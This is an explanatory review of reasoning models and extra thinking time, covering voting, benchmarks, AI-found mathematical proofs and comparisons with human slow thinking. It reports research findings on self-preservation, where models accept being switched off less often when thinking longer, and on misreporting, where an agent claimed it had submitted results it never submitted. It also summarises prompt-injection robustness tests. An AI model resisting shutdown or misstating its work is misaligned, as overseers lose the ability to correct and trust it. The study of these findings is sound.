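A developer can use more computation on a question by letting the model write a longer chain of thought, or by sampling many separate answers and choosing one. OpenAI used the second method to raise o1's score on the 2024 AIME. o1 solved 74% of the problems with one sample each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when OpenAI used a separately trained scoring function to choose among 1,000.

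Taking the most common answer is called majority voting, although the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. Suppose a model answers each of three problems ten times:

| Right answer | Answers given | One sample | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 four times, 20 three times, three other numbers once each | 40% | Right |
| 18 | 12 five times, 18 three times, two other numbers once each | 30% | Wrong |
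| 7 | 7 nine times, 8 once | 90% | Right |

On average, a single sample is right 53% of the time, while voting solves two problems out of three. Voting helps on the first problem because the wrong answers are scattered, but hurts on the second because the model gives one wrong answer most often. The right answer appears somewhere in each row, so a perfect judge would solve all three problems, and a good scoring function can beat a vote.

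Voting helped o1 much less on graduate-level science questions, where 64 samples raised its score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. o1 probably repeated the same wrong answers there, like the 12 in the second row. Voting with 64 samples raised the AIME score of GPT-4o, a standard model, from 9.3% to 13.4%, still far below o1's score with one sample.

Extra attempts are much more valuable when there is a reliable way to check them. OpenAI tested a version of o1, further trained in programming, on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points when software selected the most promising programs to submit, and would have averaged 156 with random selection. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without selection, because the contest's tests showed which programs worked.

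Researchers were already comparing these methods shortly before o1 came out. According to *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), Snell and colleagues (2024) studied repeated sampling and self-correction, and proposed a strategy for making the most of a given amount of computation. Brown and colleagues found that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Voting works only if the right answer is already the model's most common one, which is a weakness on unusual problems.

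### Switching thinking off

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, tested what happens when a reasoning model skips its long chain of thought. They used a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This model normally explores a problem in a thinking section and then writes a solution. The researchers filled in the thinking section with the words "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", so the model went straight to the solution.

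The model still wrote out its steps, so this removes exploration and checking but not the whole chain of thought. One of their examples asks for *xy*, given that

$$\log_x(y^x) = \log_y(x^{4y}) = 10$$

The two conditions simplify to *x* log<sub>*x*</sub>*y* = 10 and 4*y* log<sub>*y*</sub>*x* = 10. The two logarithms multiply to 1, so multiplying the equations gives 4*xy* = 100, so *xy* = 25. With thinking on, the model reached 25 fairly early but didn't settle on it. It tried *x* = *y* = 5, which failed, then spent a long time approximating *x* and *y* numerically before returning to 25. That response used 6,099 tokens, compared with 373 when the model skipped the thinking section.

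On two sets of theorem-proving problems, the model was about as accurate without the thinking section and used less than a third as many tokens. On mathematics and programming, removing the section made it less accurate with one attempt per problem, but its pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) caught up as k grew. Even without the section, it clearly beat a standard model of the same size on the AIME and on programming, so reasoning training had improved more than the thinking section. This is some evidence that removing the section doesn't severely handicap the model, at least when it can still write a worked solution.

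Ma and colleagues also compared the two modes under equal token limits. With about 700 tokens on an easier competition, the model scored 51.3% without the thinking section and 28.9% with it, but the limit often cut the thinking short and forced an immediate answer. At around 3,500 tokens, the model again scored higher with thinking on a single attempt. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) found similar crossovers on tasks outside mathematics. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, thinking raised the score on a test of reasoning about time by 30 percentage points. On causal reasoning, thinking scored lower at every limit tested, probably because the chains were still being cut off. Results at low limits therefore reflect the harm done by interrupting a chain of thought and are weak evidence about the value of a finished one.

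A stricter test makes the model answer immediately, without writing any steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how long a task models can complete this way, based on the time a human would need. That length has grown about half as fast as the length of software tasks that models complete with a chain of thought. The researchers conclude that most gains in capability since GPT-4 came from written reasoning.

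Requiring immediate answers also lets researchers separate the effect of more computation from the effect of the reasoning's content. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. Adding meaningless text such as "Filler: 1 2 3" before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Models released before 2024 had gained nothing from such filler. Newer models can evidently do some useful computation during the extra passes through the network, even when the text contains no intermediate results.

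### Training or thinking time?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to work out how much of the gain from reasoning models comes from their training and how much from their thinking time. It first estimated how benchmark scores rise as developers use more computation for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from general text. It then estimated that GPT-4o, a standard model, would have needed about nine times as much pre-training computation to match o1, its reasoning counterpart, on graduate-level science questions.

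To separate the effect of training from that of thinking time, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once with thinking off and once with it on. The total improvement was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in pre-training. Training and thinking time contributed about equally, which means a factor of about 3.2 from each because the gains multiply.

This estimate is very rough. Epoch AI puts the total anywhere between 1 and 100 times. The split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Even with thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so part of the share credited to training may come from longer answers. The share due to thinking also depends on how long the model thinks.

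The estimate comes from familiar kinds of mathematics and science problems, so the split could be quite different on unusual ones. In its wider collection of benchmarks, Epoch AI found essentially no improvement from reasoning models on about a tenth, including one where models guess where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks over-represent questions with clear answers, which reasoning models handle best.

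### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they think longer. In controlled tests, they asked the model for more or less thinking. In natural tests, they let the model choose how long to think, sampled five responses per question and compared the short ones with the long ones.

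In their simplest task, the prompt contains the facts that you have an apple and an orange, irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of computer code, and a question about how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. With little or no thinking, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it thought longer about the version with probabilities. In its chains of thought, it often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions. In the natural tests with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest.

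OpenAI's o3 was less affected by these distractions but had trouble with questions that resembled famous paradoxes. For example, one question gives a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of *n* share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Adding more irrelevant material made o3 more accurate, apparently because the paradox was harder to recognise.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 thought longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this. On logic-grid puzzles, the controlled tests gave mixed results, while in the natural tests the longest responses were the least accurate. In those responses, the models tended to test too many possibilities and second-guess sound deductions.

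The fifth kind of failure concerned attitudes to being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of its answers without extended thinking, but in only 47% at the longest setting. o3's rate rose slightly, from 72% to 76%.

The natural tests are weaker evidence that length itself does harm. They compare responses to the same question, so harder questions can't explain the difference, but a model may write more because it has already gone wrong. The controlled tests avoid this problem, and they showed less consistent declines. Gema and colleagues also saw no decline on several standard arithmetic benchmarks, so they had to build tasks that would produce one. Their results show that longer thinking can strengthen a bad approach, but not that it usually does.

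Thinking can also make a model worse at easy questions that contain no deliberate distraction. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested simple operations on English words and random strings of letters. When asked whether a string reads the same in both directions, Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2% of the time with thinking off and 88.6% with it on. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on the easiest tasks. Where results for random strings and English words differed significantly, the unfamiliar random strings were nearly always easier, because a model receives them in shorter tokens and can pick out the letters more reliably.

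Thinking longer helps little when a model lacks the necessary knowledge. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. More thinking did not reliably improve accuracy and often led to more invented answers, mainly because the models attempted questions they would have declined after less thinking.

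*Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2025) found that extra computation can also reduce performance if the training data did not sufficiently cover the skills a task needs. The result is worrying for unusual problems, but the paper studied transformers that learn to fit straight-line relationships from examples, a much simpler setting than a language model solving puzzles.

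### Text and pictures in Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent comparison of effort settings. The test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. The team kept an original only if at least one earlier model had failed it and at least three of four people had solved it.

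The main score is demanding. A model gets credit for a group only to the extent that it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, or 16 times in a row. If attempts were independent, a model that was right 95% of the time would score only 44%. These are the results for two models at different effort settings:

| Type of question | Gemini 3.6 Flash, thinking off | Low | High | GPT-6.2 Astra, low | Extra high |
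|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and symbols | 2.2% | 56.5% | 69.6% | 57.2% | 98.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 5.9% | 28.8% | 48.5% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Space and position | 4.8% | 24.0% | 34.6% | 72.3% | 90.1% |
| Vision | 14.9% | 30.5% | 29.2% | 83.7% | 90.2% |

A little thinking greatly improved Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy. On single attempts across the whole test, it rose from 55.0% with thinking off to 81.3% with an average of 1,000 thinking tokens, but only to 83.8% with about 3,500. The scores with thinking off may be very low partly because the model usually thinks and was prevented from doing so, so the differences between low and high effort are more reliable evidence.

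Higher effort helped much more with text and symbols than with vision. Averaged across 18 models, it added 28.5 percentage points on questions about following awkward constraints, but only 1.9 on counting objects in pictures. It also added 18.3 points on questions that require finding a rule from a few examples, although there were only four groups of these questions.

A model can recheck a calculation by reading its own working, but if it has misread a picture, the text it writes will probably repeat the mistake. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 125 new spatial puzzles that a player solves by clicking and dragging on a screen. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1% of the puzzles and people solved 94.1%. Visual errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and the strongest models failed mostly because they misread the screen. In their chains of thought, openly available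 models rarely corrected an early mistake and instead invented evidence to support it.

More effort didn't help every model on Humanity's First Exam. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored about the same overall at their lowest and highest effort settings, even though Hydrogen's average thinking grew from 601 tokens to 13,775. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of wrong answers, models had missed what had changed in the question and either solved a well-known version of it or accepted a false premise. Because the team selected questions that earlier models had failed, the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions.

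### Unfamiliar tasks at higher effort

More thinking still steadily improves scores on familiar benchmarks. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites DeepSeek's figures showing that raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. Results vary more on less familiar tasks. On the logic problems with unneeded rules, GPT-5.4 clearly benefited from thinking, but several other tests from 2026 showed no clear benefit.

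*LEAPS* (2026) tests whether models can learn patterns and keep track of changes across very long texts. Some models ran out of tokens before answering, so the researchers varied the token limit from 8,000 to 32,000. Performance sometimes improved up to 16,000, but raising the limit was not enough to solve the tasks. In one failed attempt, a model reached the limit while still tracking a long series of swaps between cups. A model can in principle solve such a problem by writing out the steps, but only if it writes enough of them.

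In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), a language model chose which experiments to try next. Changing its thinking from off to high made little difference on three tasks. The comparison was imperfect because the instructions required the model to give a reason for each choice, so it reasoned in writing even with thinking off.

*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested the scientific judgement of AI agents that run experiments. On tasks labelled "physics-wrong", more reasoning led to the necessary correction only in the Claude 5.5 generation of models. However, in 33 of 198 runs at the highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5.5 used up its allowance of input tokens, because it had to reread its earlier reasoning at every turn, and then failed to submit its results. In 16 of those runs, it wrote that it had submitted them. The next-highest setting gave equally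 good results at half the cost.

### Resistance to attack

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to resist inputs designed to make it misbehave. Attackers look for inputs that training did not prepare the model for, so testing robustness also tests how the model handles unusual problems. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., OpenAI, 2025) varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini thought while under attack. In one test, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked passage that the model had been told to ignore. The attacker used that passage to try to make the model answer 42.

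Longer thinking generally made attacks less successful, and in many cases their success rate approached zero. The team had not trained the models against these particular attacks, so the improvement came from applying existing abilities for longer. Longer thinking helped much less reliably where the rules were open to interpretation. When a request could be read as either harmless or forbidden, attackers sometimes found a wording that worked however long the model thought. In some other cases, the first small increases in thinking time made an attack more likely to work.

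Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models can also benefit from longer thinking, but that it makes a model less robust if attackers can see its intermediate steps.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that a model gains more robustness from extra thinking when the parts of an attack more closely resemble its training data. In its experiments, models that were already fairly robust gained the most. If so, thinking can help a model handle a new combination of familiar parts, but protects it much less when the parts are new.

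## Open research problems and paid work

Most of the tests so far had known answers, which the training data may have contained. A model can't memorise the solution to an open research problem, because nobody has found one. It can still have learned published methods and related theorems from its training data, and a proof may need only an unusual combination of them. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck says in Hulick's *How AI solved an open math problem* that models are good at "combining existing things".

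In an early example from May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved its result within weeks.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with hundreds of other results from an internal model that it described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The conjecture is about puzzles like this one. A, B and C each get a number from 0 to 4, and counting wraps from 4 back to 0. B must be one more than A, C one more than B, and A one more than C. Starting with A = 0 gives B = 1 and C = 2, but then the last rule requires A = 3. No choice of numbers satisfies all three rules, though satisfying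 two is easy. The puzzles are called "unique" because, under each rule, choosing one number fixes the other.

If some choice satisfies every rule, a computer can find it quickly by trying each value for A and following the rules from there. This stops working when even the best choice breaks a few rules, because the rules to ignore aren't known in advance. The conjecture is that for any small percentage, such as 1%, if each letter has enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold together from one in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

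The conjecture matters because it implies that, for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). One such problem is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum possible number of links between the groups.

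Proofs in this area usually start from a problem known to be hard and turn it into a puzzle of this kind. Each possible solution is written in a redundant code, and the puzzle's rules check small pieces of that code. A genuine solution must pass nearly every check, and anything else must fail nearly every one. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture for years, told him that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The proof uses neither of the two codes she would have expected.

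Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, reached a similar conclusion. Xie had an AI model read the proofs of 38 prominent results from the release, pick out the main devices and search for earlier versions of them. The model rated the code in the Unique Games proof as new. The code adds random noise that rarely changes what a genuine solution decodes to but exposes certain imitations. Its design also lets the proof use an existing theorem unchanged, so even this proof joins a new part to an old one. Here are four of the ratings:

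| Problem | Rating of the main device |
|---|---|
| The Unique Games Conjecture | New |
| Whether a program can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions (it can't) | New |
| How closely fractions can approximate π | Combination bordering on new |
| The Hodge conjecture for one special class of shapes | Combination |

These ratings are provisional, because a model can miss an earlier version of an idea. Xie also found many established methods applied in new settings, such as a 1983 theorem about maps that helped settle an unrelated question in algebra. None of the 38 proofs introduced a new theory on the scale of the largest human ones.

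Experts had also been making progress on the Unique Games Conjecture. When rumours of OpenAI's proof spread in September, three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite at some point in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the speed can become infinite, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth.

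In the solution, a vortex shrinks and stretches as it spins faster. Its energy stays finite even though its speed has no limit. To see how this is possible, suppose a flow has many layers, each twice as fast as the last and half as wide in every direction. Energy grows with the square of the speed and with the volume, so each layer has 4 × 1/8, or half, the energy of the one before. The total energy is therefore less than twice that of the first layer, however many layers there are.

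The idea of building a solution from layers came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that reaches infinite speed. But adding the layers together made the outside force rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. OpenAI's agents overcame this difficulty. Most researchers had been using a different strategy, so the most unusual step was the change of strategy, which humans had made and the agents could read about.

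OpenAI began on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It gave agents a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code, and assigned separate groups to prove and disprove that flows stay smooth. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had around 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

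The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent. Willison calculated that the roughly 300 billion tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach for about a year, with help from language models. In August, they proved that the Euler equations can also produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They announced the result hours before OpenAI published its own proof. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of their method. He had also used OpenAI's models for the work, and Quanta Magazine took his statement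 to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to that work.

OpenAI denies this. It acknowledges that rumours prompted its effort, and that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force. But it maintains that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before publication. It also points out that its own Euler result involves no outside force and that the proofs differ significantly. OpenAI called it unlikely, but not impossible, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

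Apart from credit, the dispute matters because researchers now discuss unpublished ideas with models from companies whose models later attempt the same problem, and outsiders can't rule out contamination by this route. The rumours were inaccurate, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved a prize problem, but they encouraged OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on problems it might otherwise have left alone.

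### Elliptic curves and a known technique

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Mathematicians are interested in solutions that are whole numbers or fractions, because they can use known solutions to find others. On *y*² = *x*³ + 17, for example, the line through (−2, 3) and (−1, 4) meets the curve again at (4, 9). A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all the others, apart from at most a finite number. This example has rank 2, and high ranks are extremely rare.

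Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record had reached only 29 by 2024. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days. Their prompt was fairly simple, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. Further searches, many of them AI-assisted, examined roughly 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32.

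All the new curves came from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which finds promising candidates by slicing through a particular surface. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has since found several other useful surfaces. But the mathematician Lewis Combes sees no sign that anyone, human or computer, has a method for producing ever higher ranks. The records are new facts, but compared with the Unique Games proof, they are much weaker evidence of handling an unusual problem, because the searchers already knew what to do. They also show that being able to check answers easily isn't enough to produce a new idea.

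### Reasoning, scale and checking

None of these results measures the effect of o1-style training, because nobody reported giving a standard model the same problems, tools and number of tokens. Written steps must have helped in one sense, since a long proof is a series of written steps. But to show that the training helped, researchers would have to show that a model without it couldn't produce the proof under the same conditions.

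Software that organises many copies of a model may matter as much here as it did in the ARC-AGI games. In November 2026, a system at the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the advantages of quantum computers. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes how some copies of an Anthropic model searched for existing ideas or proposed new ones, while others combined and tested the ideas or supervised the work. But OpenAI said that most of its October results came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Those single-agent results are better evidence of what one model can do, but OpenAI's statement doesn't specify whether they include the Unique Games proof.

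Automatic checking lets a company try many approaches and publish only what works. Lean checked the Unique Games and Navier–Stokes proofs, but most of the October manuscripts had no Lean version. OpenAI withdrew some manuscripts within two days, according to a Retraction Watch report cited in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Companies also choose which successes to announce, so outsiders can't calculate how often the models succeed.

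Failures are hard to interpret as well. In September, OpenAI also tried the other open prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, but moved agents away from them before the effort ended. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November, Anthropic's models proved a more general version of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Anthropic and OpenAI then released separate proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day.

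### Work without an automatic check

Unlike a proof, which a computer can check, most paid work needs a person to judge it. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The top score rose from 2.5% at first to 41.3% by November 2026. Leading agents already ran on reasoning models by late 2025, so this rise doesn't show how much reasoning training contributed. Freelance projects also often belong to familiar types, even though their details differ.

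In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. An agent with a fixed score to improve can keep trying changes and retain those that raise it, but it can't use this method to decide which question to ask or what evidence would answer it. Reasoning models have also been trained largely on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and earlier comparisons found that gains in mathematics don't always carry over to other subjects.

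The mathematical papers contain some evidence of this gap. Lean can check a proof's logic but not whether a reader can follow it. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper "horribly written", with irrelevant citations and unexplained steps. Buckmaster described the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him as the most horrendous he had ever read, and apologised for publishing one paper that he considered "AI slop".

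Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested open-ended work more directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The authors of the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote:

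| Criterion | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both overall scores were clear rejections, though not mainly for lack of ideas. The agents proposed directions much like the original authors', then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. More deliberation would not obviously have helped, because the agents already had the criticism and the time to act on it.

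The study covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but Claude Fable 5.2 is newer than either model. A single round of tests also can't show that the gap is growing. Older studies do suggest that having an idea is easier for models than judging whether it will work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes experiments in which reviewers found a model's research ideas more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the model's advantage disappeared.

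Some long and untidy tasks have gone much better. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it on Apple's App Store, needing help only once, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. However, the task specified what to produce, and Apple's approval was a clear sign of success. Freelance projects also usually come with a description of the finished work, while the research agents had to decide what would count as a good answer.

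## Comparison with human slow thinking

OpenAI has compared its reasoning models with people from the start. In its o1 launch post, it likened the chain of thought to the way a person "may think for a long time before responding to a difficult question". In 2026, when a journalist asked Bubeck about the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, he answered that "the model is reasoning like a human would" (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026). If so, reasoning models might handle unfamiliar problems about as well as people who stop and think. But the comparison combines several claims, and some are much better supported than others.

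### Fast and slow thinking in psychology

Daniel Kahneman popularised the idea of slow thinking in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In one of his examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Kahneman attributes the first answer to System 1, which is fast and automatic, and the correction to System 2, which is slow and takes effort. He treats the two systems as useful fictions, not as separate parts of the brain.

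A standard model answers immediately, like fast human thinking (System 1), while a reasoning model takes longer, like slow thinking (System 2). *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), by Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, defines slow thinking as thinking that needs working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently considering. Slow thinking also lets people imagine a situation without confusing it with what they believe. Slowness and correct answers often accompany such thinking but aren't part of the definition.

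A long chain of thought isn't enough to count as slow thinking by this standard. The chain serves as a kind of memory, and models often try assumptions such as *x* = *y* = 5. However, people can hold only a few items in working memory, while a reasoning model can reread tens of thousands of tokens.

In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh reject the division of thinking into two types. The division assumes that thinking is either unconscious, unintentional, effortless and hard to control, or the opposite of all four. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown that these properties go together. A skilled typist, for example, types intentionally but with little effort. Four yes-or-no properties allow 16 combinations, but a strict two-system theory allows only two. If they are right, there is no clear answer to whether o1 has a System 2, although researchers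 can still ask about each property separately.

In *Advancing Theorizing about Fast-and-Slow Thinking* (2023), Wim De Neys questions the assumption that some correct answers can come only from slow thinking. In several experiments, people answered a problem under time pressure and then had time to reconsider. Those who ended up with the right answer had often given it the first time. A correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem is therefore weak evidence that someone deliberated.

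The same is true of language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) presents the chain of thought as a System 2 process, because writing out steps helped ChatGPT models avoid the traps in problems of this kind. But the models also solved a large majority of the problems when they had to give the shortest possible answer.

### Results, effort and process

Someone who compares o1 with a person could mean that they get similar results, that the same problems take them both more effort, or that they reach their answers by a similar process. Suppose two people multiply 48 by 25. One uses long multiplication, and the other divides 48 by 4 and adds two zeros, because 25 is a quarter of 100. Both get 1,200, and both would need longer for 4,848 × 25. The difference in process shows only when they multiply 48 by 37, where the shortcut doesn't work.

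There is therefore reason to expect a model and a person to keep behaving alike on unusual problems if they use the same method. If they only get the same answers and find roughly the same problems harder, they could diverge as soon as the problems become unfamiliar.

### Response times and token counts

The best-known evidence for similar effort comes from a 2025 study by Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT. They gave the same problems to people and to DeepSeek-R1 and compared the people's response times with the number of tokens in the model's chain of thought. They counted tokens rather than seconds because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. The seven tasks were arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, a second type of logic problem, relational problems like the height puzzle, intuitive judgements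 and ARC puzzles.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, who repeated six of the tasks with other models, write the measure of similarity as

$$r = \mathrm{corr}(\log C_i,\ \log T_i)$$

*C<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens the model writes on problem *i*, and *T<sub>i</sub>* is the human response time. The correlation *r* between their logarithms is 1 if the logarithms rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It doesn't measure whether effort grows by the same factor for people and the model. If three problems take people 2, 4 and 8 seconds and a model 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, *r* is exactly 1, although the people's effort grew fourfold and the model's a hundredfold.

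For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation within a task averaged 0.57 (de Varda, 2025), which accounts for about a third of the variation between problems. Across task averages, the correlation was 0.97, but this figure is less informative because it rests on only seven points. Arithmetic took the least effort and ARC puzzles the most for both people and the model, but almost any system that works in steps would need more steps for an ARC puzzle than for a sum.

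De Varda and Fedorenko don't claim that the models recreate human intelligence. De Varda points out that the models' chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. He suspects that the real computation happens in some form other than language, as he thinks it does in people.

Hu and Wang summarise three objections from critics. Vankov and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote long chains even for 2 + 2, and that changing its effort setting hardly affected accuracy on five of six tasks. They suggested that the length reflects a learned habit. Yueqing Hu, who co-wrote the later study, argued that the text might not represent the computation behind it. Dujmović compared the case to a bird and a car, which can behave alike in some respects without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing how effort varies with difficulty,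 not claiming that the mechanism is the same.

Hu and Wang then tested two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings. The correlations barely changed, but on many of the problems the token counts barely changed either, so this is weak evidence that the similarity persists when effort changes. Their arithmetic results are better evidence that token counts reflect more than a habit of writing at length. Harder sums, such as those that require carrying, took more tokens than easier ones in 47 of 48 comparisons. Because effort hardly affected the token counts in arithmetic, the 48 are closer to 16 comparisons repeated three times. Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums used numerals but not when they used words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern.

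However, the form of an arithmetic problem shows how hard it is, so a model could have learned that long sums usually need long answers. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) used short stories whose difficulty is harder to judge from their form. In one, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and afterwards "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The reader has to choose between two explanations, that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but nothing in the form of the question indicates how hard the choice is.

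Arthur collected answers from 120 people on 160 such questions and removed the effect of question length, since longer questions take longer to read. The correlation between a model's token count and people's response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. It was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, a standard model prompted to think step by step. That difference could be due to chance, so it is hard to conclude that reasoning training causes the similarity.

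People and models also tended to fail on the same questions. People were right 82.5% of the time on questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, on questions it got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models reason about the stories rather than recall memorised answers. But some questions may be ambiguous, which would lead people and models to make the same errors whatever method they used.

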